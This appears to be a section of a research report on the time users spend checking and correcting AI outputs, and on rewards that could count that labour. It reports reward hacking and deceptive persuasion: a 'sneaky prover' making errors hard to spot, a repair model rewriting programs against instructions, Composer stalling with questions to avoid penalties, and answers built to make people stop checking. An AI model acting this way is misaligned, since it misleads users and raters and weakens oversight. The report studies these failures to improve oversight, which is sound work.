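Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice or fatigue may therefore have affected their accuracy.

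### Correctness rewards can also make answers harder to check

The comparison model was rewarded only for right answers, yet its solutions became harder to check. The reward gave no credit for clarity, so training could change the writing in any way that didn't reduce accuracy. Raters' preference for confident or polished writing can't explain the result, because the reward didn't depend on raters. Replacing raters with an answer key can therefore remove their mistakes from the training signal and still increase the checking time $t$.

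Correctness rewards don't always have this effect. In the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, correctness rewards raised the false positive rate much less than the flawed rewards did. The two experiments differed in their tasks, models and amount of training, so comparing them doesn't show which of these differences matters.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) also found mixed effects in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. To measure how complete the written reasoning was, they removed the answer from it and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer with and without the original question.

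In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-3B, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On one matrix task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan, but on a geometry task its reasoning gained concrete calculations that another reader could repeat. Sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model could solve many of the other tasks without using its written reasoning, so the reward did little to keep that reasoning complete.

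They then added rewards for sufficient reasoning and for reasoning that influenced the model's answer. Both qualities improved, and accuracy matched that of ordinary training. This suggests that the legibility tax isn't inevitable, although the study used another model as the checker rather than people.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 larger open models. They gave two small models progressively longer parts of each piece and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked second to last for usefulness to the small models. More accurate models tended to rank lower for usefulness, but the correlation was weak (–0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and ranked first for usefulness.

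This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the 12 models differ in many other ways. Poor reasoning may also matter little to users who never read it. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the models' reasoning.

### Separating the solution from its explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a developer could avoid the tax by training one model to solve problems and another to make its solutions readable. Kim and Lee have since tried this. They trained a "solver" purely for correctness, then a "translator" that rewrites each solution for a smaller verifier without changing the answer. The translator gets more reward for convincing the verifier when the answer is correct. Because it must also keep wrong answers, it sometimes has to argue for a mistake. In those cases,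 Kim and Lee increase the penalty as the explanation's verifier score rises above average, but they penalize explanations that score at or below average even more. The translator therefore still has some incentive to make the solver's mistakes look right.

These are the results on 1,024 grade-school math problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
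| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the comparison probably exaggerates the ordinary prover's loss of accuracy because, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, that prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its score. They also used Llama 2, which was already old when they published, and didn't test whether people could check the translated solutions. They observed only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

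A translated solution may not show how the solver found its answer. This doesn't matter to a user who wants to know whether the answer is right, as long as each step of the translation is valid.

### Giving raters an AI critic

Developers can also leave the answers as they are and help raters find the errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws in short summaries of longer texts. Those who also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the same model, people without help found flaws in 54% of cases and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. Those with help found flaws in 78% of cases and gave an average rating of 4.9.

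Part of this increase could have come from raters accepting false criticisms. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw in each. Other people found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms and 73% of the unassisted ones valid, so help produced more valid criticisms with nearly the same share of false alarms. Help made little difference to how long people took.

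In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to find errors in code. They paid people to insert bugs into programs, then used RLHF to reward criticisms that raters judged more helpful. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than reviewers from the group that rated ChatGPT's outputs. These reviewers could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, so a short time limit doesn't explain what they missed. McAleese and colleagues attribute the missed bugs mainly to the brevity of the human reviews, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge.

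The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. When people could delete or edit its comments, the reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and had fewer false alarms, though still more than reviews by people alone. Dismissing each false alarm takes time, which adds to the verification labor.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without a critic, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

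This is direct evidence that raters missed serious problems in data collected to train a widely used product. People reviewed only the "flawless" answers that the critic had objected to, so the 24% figure doesn't apply to all "flawless" answers. In the other 76% of the reviewed cases, the objection was false or too minor to change the rating much.

McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved ratings. They assume that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but note that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. Better ratings also may not reduce users' work, because a rater with a critic may correctly approve a program that a user would need an hour to understand. If developers reward only correctness, better raters push training towards the same objective that made Kirchner and colleagues' solutions harder to read.

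### Evidence helps raters more than verdicts

Both critic studies are several generations of models old. A later one, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested assisted rating on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It was right more often than people overall, but not on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. There it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore left those sentences to people:

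| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Showing people search results and quotations from web pages made them more accurate when the AI's verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict made them even more accurate when the verdict was right, but less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

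The benefit faded as raters gained practice. In a later round, raters without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at first (counting individual ratings rather than majority votes). On the uncertain sentences, evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence lowered it. A developer would need to keep testing whether an assistant still helps, because one that helps new raters may mislead experienced ones.

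Critics might save time as well as improve accuracy. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people who answered English exam questions took 22.4 minutes, while those who assessed criticisms of answers took 15.5. But these are different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how long an ordinary user would need to check an answer.

### Whether people can check what a small model can

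Prover-verifier training helps users only if the small verifier model is a good stand-in for a person. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well the results carried over to people. They also found that training became unstable when the verifier's initial training had used a ten-thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow.

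People are hard to place on this scale because they know things about everyday life that a small model doesn't, but they read far more slowly and get tired. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a person may misjudge a check even after being told exactly what to check, whereas the theory behind these games usually assumes a reliable checker.

Long documents are probably the hardest case for the assumption. A small model can read thousands of words in seconds and compare every figure with its source. In Roytburg and colleagues' study, three of the models whose reasoning helped small models most wrote about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens per problem, with a lot of repetition, which would take a person more than ten minutes to read. Gemma-3-12B averaged only 686 tokens, but its reasoning ranked seventh for usefulness. Extra steps can make an answer easier for a small model to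 check while adding to a person's reading time, and Kirchner and colleagues' reward doesn't directly limit that time. Their raters did get faster, but on problems that take a few lines to solve.

In expert fields, the small model and the person may lack different knowledge. A tax adviser may spot an outdated rule that a small model accepts, while a client may not understand a step that the model can check easily. Roytburg and colleagues found that their measure predicted how well small models could check reasoning in math and logic, but was less reliable when the reasoning depended on facts. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a paper on datasets of annotated errors for testing checking methods, notes that even experts often find AI solutions hard to verify. A solution written for a small model may not help them, and nobody appears to have repeated the human test on expert work.

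The method also needs known answers, both to train the verifier and to decide whether a solution fits the prover's role. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, as in RLHF, they found no significant improvement in people's judgments, though this result comes from the flawed pilot. If a model can satisfy a fixed checker without being right, training runs into the problem Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests.

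Other models' verdicts might replace some of the known answers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that single AI judges and reward models often accept wrong answers. They got much better at picking correct solutions by combining the scores of many judges and reward models, using known answers for only 1% of the questions. They then trained a very small model to imitate the combined scores, and it kept nearly all of the benefit. But they used these scores to choose between finished answers, not to make answers clearer, and a score from a small model gives a person nothing to check. Their tests also used questions with definite answers, unlike requests for a business plan or career advice.

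## Counting the user's checking and correcting in the reward

Business plans and emails have no single correct answer to check against, but users often correct a draft before sending it, and the corrections show roughly how much work it still needed. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a writing assistant that aims to minimize these corrections.

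### A writing assistant that learns from edits

The researchers measure corrections by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They count edits in tokens. Counted in words instead, changing "The meeting is on Monday" to "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon" takes one substitution and two insertions, so the distance is 3. If the user leaves the draft unchanged, the distance is 0.

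The CIPHER algorithm assumes that edits come from preferences the user hasn't stated, such as a liking for bullet points. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents (five in the best versions). A language model combines the preferences inferred from those documents into one description, which goes into the prompt for the new draft. If the user's edits to that draft exceed a small threshold, the language model writes a new description of preferences that would explain them. The model's weights never change, so edit distance is used here to score the assistant but not yet as a training reward.

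In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user. The simulated user wanted different styles for different sources, for example brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages and an informal tone for emails to friends. These are the total edits over 200 documents, in tokens:

| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Best version of CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
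| Assistant told the preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced edits by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Methods that learned a single description for all documents produced worse summaries than no learning did, probably because they applied one source's style to all the others. In a small test, three people edited a mix of 20 summaries to fit given preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those from the assistant that knew the preferences.

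All the preferences concerned style, and the simulated user checked only whether a draft met them. It would have made no edits to a summary with the right bullet points and a wrong date. The experiment shows that an assistant can reduce rewriting, which is part of integration, but doesn't test whether it can reduce checking.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a simulated user's edits. They used two methods, training the model to imitate the edited text and using DPO to train it to prefer the edited text to the draft. Combining the two worked best for summaries. Edits fell from 0.95 to 0.21 per token of the draft when the training data came from a user who corrected everything. When the data came from a user who corrected only some of each draft's faults, imitation alone barely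 helped (0.94 to 0.93), because the model was copying partly corrected text.

Misra and colleagues also analyzed a third method, reinforcement learning on a predicted edit cost, but did not run it because it was hard to implement. Their mathematical guarantees for learning from edits by imitation or DPO assume that a user always has some chance of turning a draft into the best possible response. That assumption fails when the draft contains an error the user cannot find.

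### Bug fixes with smaller changes

Edit distance can also measure how much a model changes somebody else's work. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to repair faulty programs. Rewarding it only for passing tests taught it to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. A programmer then has to read the entire new program to check the repair.

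The researchers therefore trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell human fixes from the model's. The reward was

$$R = (\text{1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0}) \times D$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the fix. A fix that passes the tests and looks 80% likely to be human earns 0.8, a rewrite that passes and looks 10% likely earns 0.1, and a fix that fails earns nothing however human it looks. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests-only reward, and the changes stayed close in size to those that people make. Training on the discriminator alone also kept the changes small, but didn't make the fixes more accurate.

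Damani and colleagues measured the distance from the faulty program to the model's fix, whereas Gao and colleagues measured it from the model's draft to the user's correction. A smaller change probably takes less time to review, but Damani and colleagues didn't time any reviewers.

### What an edit count leaves out

If a user spends 40 minutes comparing a report with its sources, finds nothing wrong and sends it, the edit distance is 0. It is also 0 if the user sends the report unread with a wrong figure in it. If the user spends 40 minutes finding that figure and then corrects one digit, the distance is about 1. Deleting an unwanted closing paragraph takes five seconds but may count as 100.

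In the cost formula, edits reflect part of the term for redoing work, $p(1-m)h$, but not the checking time $t$ or the missed errors, $pmL$. A model trained to minimize edits could therefore improve its score by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that users don't notice. Ratings have the same weakness, but edits have the advantage of coming from someone who needs the result and has a reason to get it right.

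### Rewards that already include some of the user's effort

Some systems train on broader measures of effort. For *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the user and continue each conversation for a few turns. The reward for a response was the average value of these continuations, which they calculated as

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\ 1) + \text{judge's score}$$

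The tokens are those the user reads and writes, $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and the judge is an AI model that scores how engaging the conversation is. On math problems, the best version shortened conversations from about 3,400 tokens to 2,370, while accuracy rose from 11% to 16.5%. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with different assistants, the trained model cut the time they spent by 10.4% and raised their satisfaction by 17.6%.

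This trained penalty on users' work saved real people time, but it counts reading and writing, not checking. Giving the source of a figure adds tokens and so increases the penalty, although it may save the reader a long search.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalize an agent for asking questions that are hard to answer. The reward drops by 0.1 for each question the simulated user has to think about and then can't answer, and by 0.5 for each one that would require further work, such as reading through code. The agent gets a small bonus if all its questions are easy. On a task of finding which parts of a program need changing, 75.6% of sessions took little effort from the user when the agent was trained on the full reward, compared with 42.5% when it was trained only on task success. The full-reward agent's task score was only slightly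 lower, at 56.3 out of 100 compared with 56.8.

When evaluating agents, Sun and colleagues also count a session as high-effort if the agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything, because the user then has to verify and correct the answer. This is close to what this report calls hidden verification labor. However, the effort penalties in the training reward apply to the agent's questions.

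### Estimating what a check costs

A reward that counts the user's checking needs an estimate of how much checking an answer takes. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) defines verification cost for each claim rather than for the whole task. In logic puzzles, it is the smallest number of clues that together contradict the claim.

Suppose each person in a puzzle has one house and one pet, and two of the clues are that the Dane lives in the red house and that the cat lives there. The claim that the Dane lives in the blue house contradicts the first clue, so its verification cost is 1. The claim that the Dane owns the dog is consistent with either clue alone but not with both together, so its verification cost is 2. A program can calculate the exact verification cost when it generates the puzzle.

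The researchers used the measure to study when models give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. With reasoning switched off, eight models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue could refute it, and in 29.7% when refuting it took 4 to 16 clues. Much of the difference came from puzzles the models couldn't solve in the first place.

Developers can use the idea that one claim in an answer can be much harder to check than another. But the number of clues doesn't measure how long a claim takes to check. A person may take longer to find the two relevant clues among thirty than to combine them, and most claims outside puzzles have no list of clues.

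Other work measures checking in money or computation. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates the cost of fact-checking AI-written misinformation by counting a checking agent's web searches, at 2.5 cents each, and adding the price of its tokens. Searches make up about two-thirds of the total, and the tokens alone cost more than generating the article did. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) adds the expected loss from remaining errors to the price of the check, much as the formula for $C$ does. A more thorough check is then worthwhile only if it adds no more to the price than it saves in expected loss.

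Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when to check an answer and when to discard it and generate another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that generating an answer takes 1 unit of effort and checking it takes 10. A score that takes negligible effort to compute shows that half of the answers have an 80% chance of being right and the others 20%. Checking only the better half takes an average of $1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$ units per answer generated and finds a right one $0.5 \times 0.8 = 40\%$ of the time, so each right answer takes $6/0.4 = 15$ units. Checking everything takes 11 units per answer and succeeds half the time, so each right answer takes 22. Dughmi and colleagues prove that the best policy is always to check only the answers whose chance of being right meets a single threshold. A system that applied this policy before showing anything to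 a user could save the user from checking answers that are probably wrong.

Checks that take little effort also make errors that nobody sees. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the record of a training run can't be used to determine how many wrong answers its grader accepted. If a grader accepts 100 answers, the record contains the same answers and scores whether all of them are right or 30 are wrong, so no analysis of it can distinguish the two cases. Detecting the errors requires auditing some of the accepted answers to establish whether they are right. In the paper's experiments, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

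The same reasoning applies to a log of users' edits, because an unedited draft looks the same whether it was right or the user missed an error.

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, build such audits into routine checking. Cheap checkers accept answers they score highly, reject those they score low, and pass uncertain ones to an expensive but reliable check. A small random share of the clear cases also goes to the reliable check, because otherwise a lenient checker could keep accepting wrong answers unnoticed.

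None of these papers measures how much time users spend checking and correcting outputs. They use clue counts, web searches, tokens, hidden tests, answer keys and labels of correctness instead. They show how to decide when a check is worth doing and how to estimate what it misses, but someone would still have to time users to count their work in the reward.

### A candidate reward and the data it needs

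The closest published objective comes from OpenAI's work on automated code review. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) want each comment by an AI reviewer to be worth more than the trouble it causes. In simplified notation, they aim for the highest value of

$$qS - v - (1-q)F$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the comment is right, $S$ is what it saves if so, $v$ is the effort a person spends verifying it, and $F$ is the harm from a false alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a comment has a 70% chance of being right, would save 60 minutes if it is, takes 10 to verify, and wastes another 20 if it's wrong. It is worth $42 - 10 - 6 = 26$ minutes. A correct comment about a typo in someone's private notes can have negative value, because reading it takes more time than fixing the typo saves. The post presents the formula as an aim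 and doesn't say it was the actual training reward. OpenAI did train the reviewer to make fewer wrong or unimportant comments, and developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments it made.

A similar reward for AI outputs in general would subtract the expected verification cost from the value of the output, $V$:

$$R = V - \left[\,t + p(1-m)h + pmL\,\right]$$

This reward is hypothetical, and none of the systems described above trains on it. If $V$ is the 60 minutes that the task takes by hand, answer A from the earlier example gets a reward of $60 - 13.4 = 46.6$, answer B gets 6.8, and a refusal that takes no time to read gets 0.

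Developers would need three kinds of data. One is timed checks, which would provide $t$. These checks would have to include outputs that users accept unchanged, which edit logs record as requiring no work.

Researchers could estimate $m$, the share of wrong outputs that people accept as right, with seeded errors, which they plant in outputs so that they know what a checker should find. The test also needs outputs without errors, because a checker who objects to everything would catch every planted error. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of AI models on financial statements, many models caught the planted errors only by also flagging clean statements, and 9 of 14 complete runs had a severe bias of this kind. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for the automatic detector that Wen and colleagues tried.

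Later outcomes would therefore have to provide the other three quantities: how often outputs turn out to be wrong ($p$), how long repairs take ($h$) and how much harm missed errors do ($L$). Like hindsight ratings, these outcomes include only errors that are eventually discovered. Trębacz and colleagues report one such outcome, fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but give no figures.

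### Why a penalty on checking time fails

Of these quantities, checking time is the easiest to record, so a developer might subtract only that. Suppose answer C opens with a confident summary and a line saying that all its figures match the source. Users spend 3 minutes on it and miss nine errors in ten. With the same values as before ($h = 60$, $p = 0.1$ and $L = 300$), its cost is

$$3 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 300 = 3 + 0.6 + 27 = 30.6$$

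Answer A takes 5 minutes to check and has a total of 13.4. A penalty on time alone would still favor C, which takes 3 minutes, and training would push the model towards answers that persuade people to stop checking.

The full reward clearly separates A from C. If a developer knows whether each training answer is right, a right answer earns $V - t$, which is 55 for A and 57 for C. A wrong answer earns $V - t - (1-m)h - mL$, which is –29 for A and –219 for C. The two minutes that C saves when it is right don't make up for its much lower reward when it is wrong.

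Real answers can behave like C. In the *HoT* experiment, people who saw highlighted facts judged answers in 47 seconds on average, about 15 seconds faster than people who saw none, but they caught fewer of the wrong answers (55%). A reward for speed would have favored the highlighted answers.

Spending longer on a check doesn't guarantee a better one either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged claims with the help of ChatGPT's explanations were right only 35% of the time when the explanation was wrong, compared with 49% for people without help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down, and explanations in general increased reliance on the AI largely when it was wrong.

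### Time to a fixed accuracy

A better measure is how long people need to reach a fixed accuracy, such as catching 90% of wrong answers while accepting 90% of right ones. A persuasive answer can't score better by getting people to stop checking early, because they would then miss the accuracy target.

To measure how long checking takes, researchers could give people right and wrong versions of the same output, randomly assign them different time limits, and see at which limit they reach a target accuracy. They need both versions because anyone can accept a right answer in a second without checking it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes close to this design. It fixed the share of right answers at 70%, timed people as they checked, and analyzed accuracy on the wrong answers separately. People checked faster with either of two automated aids than with the source document alone. The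 study compared time and accuracy but didn't measure how long each group would have needed to reach the same accuracy.

The three invented answers show how much the choice of measure matters. Answer C's users miss 90% of errors after 3 minutes. If users who keep checking find the same share of the remaining errors in each equal period, Answer C's users would need about 22 3-minute periods to get down to 10%, because $0.9^{22}$ is about 0.1.

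| | Checking time, $t$ | Errors missed, $m$ | Total cost, $C$ | Time to miss only 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 10% | 13.4 | 5 |
| Answer B | 40 | 30% | 53.2 | 76 |
| Answer C | 3 | 90% | 30.6 | 66 |

Checking B or C properly takes longer than the 60 minutes it takes to do the task by hand. Real users may check faster, for example if they open the sources, or slower if rereading doesn't help.

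Total time, including time spent fixing missed errors, is still the better guide to what users lose, but it depends on how long a missed error takes to fix ($L$), which is hard to know. C takes less total time than B when $L$ is 300 minutes, but more once $L$ reaches about 680. Measuring how long users take to reach a fixed accuracy doesn't require knowing $L$. The accuracy target should still depend on the stakes, since missing one error in ten may be acceptable in a restaurant list but not in a prescription.

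The measure also doesn't reflect how often a model is wrong, so it can't replace a reward for correctness. A developer could combine the two, as Damani and colleagues combined tests with their discriminator, so that only correct answers get a reward, and a larger one if people can confirm them faster. Wrong answers would need a separate penalty that grows with the time people take to find the error, because otherwise training wouldn't encourage the model to make its mistakes easy to find.

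### Expense and differences between people

The main objection is the amount of labor required. Testing 100 outputs at four time limits with 20 people each takes 8,000 checks, or more than 1,300 hours at an average of ten minutes per check. In that time, raters could make about 100,000 ratings at the median of 47 seconds that *PERSONAJUDGE* reports. Reinforcement learning can involve far more than 100 outputs, so developers would have to train a model to predict the results of the checks. The model in training could then exploit the predictor's mistakes, as it can with any reward model. Regularly auditing the predictor with new timed checks would limit this but require more labor.

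It takes less work to use checking and correcting time only to choose between finished models. Misra and colleagues did something similar when they trained several versions of a model and let an algorithm shift work to whichever version needed the fewest edits. A company with three candidate models could time people as they check and correct a few hundred outputs from each, then decide which to release. This wouldn't teach a model to write checkable answers, but it could keep the company from releasing one whose answers are much harder to check.

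People also vary a lot in how long they take to check an answer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people spent an average of 64.7 seconds per question on ordinary written reasoning and 57.9 on an interactive graph. The standard deviation was about 41 seconds for both, and the time differences between formats were not statistically significant. By the usual formula, reliably detecting a difference of 6.8 seconds would take about 570 independent measurements per format. Fewer would be needed if the same people checked both formats, and far fewer for larger differences, like the one between A and C.

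An average can also hide differences between users. A table of formulas may help an accountant but slow down the accountant's client, so a reward based on the average could make answers worse for one of them. Gao and colleagues' assistant learned different preferences for different kinds of document, which suggests a partial solution. But learning how long each person takes to check answers requires monitoring them closely, which many users would reasonably refuse.

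### Terse answers and unnecessary questions

Any penalty on users' effort rewards a model for saying less. An answer without figures gives the user none to check, and a vague claim such as "costs may rise or fall" never needs correcting. The user then has to find the missing information elsewhere, and the time spent checking the answer doesn't include this work.

The company behind the code editor Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how real users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the company hadn't noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.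 Training on users' responses also brought modest benefits. In a test with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The value $V$ in the candidate reward is meant to prevent this. An answer that leaves out what the user asked for has little value, so it gains nothing from being quick to check, and a refusal scores 0 while A scores 46.6. Refusing is better only when the expected time spent checking and correcting exceeds the value. If B-style answers were wrong half the time, for example, each would take the user 106 minutes on average to check and correct and would score –46, so the user would be better off with a plain "I don't know".

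But this works only if the developer can measure $V$, and for a business plan or career advice that again means asking someone how useful the answer was. A rater who overvalues confident prose would then inflate $V$ instead of the rating. Measuring the user's checking and correcting separately would at least keep the rater's impression of quality from hiding that work too.
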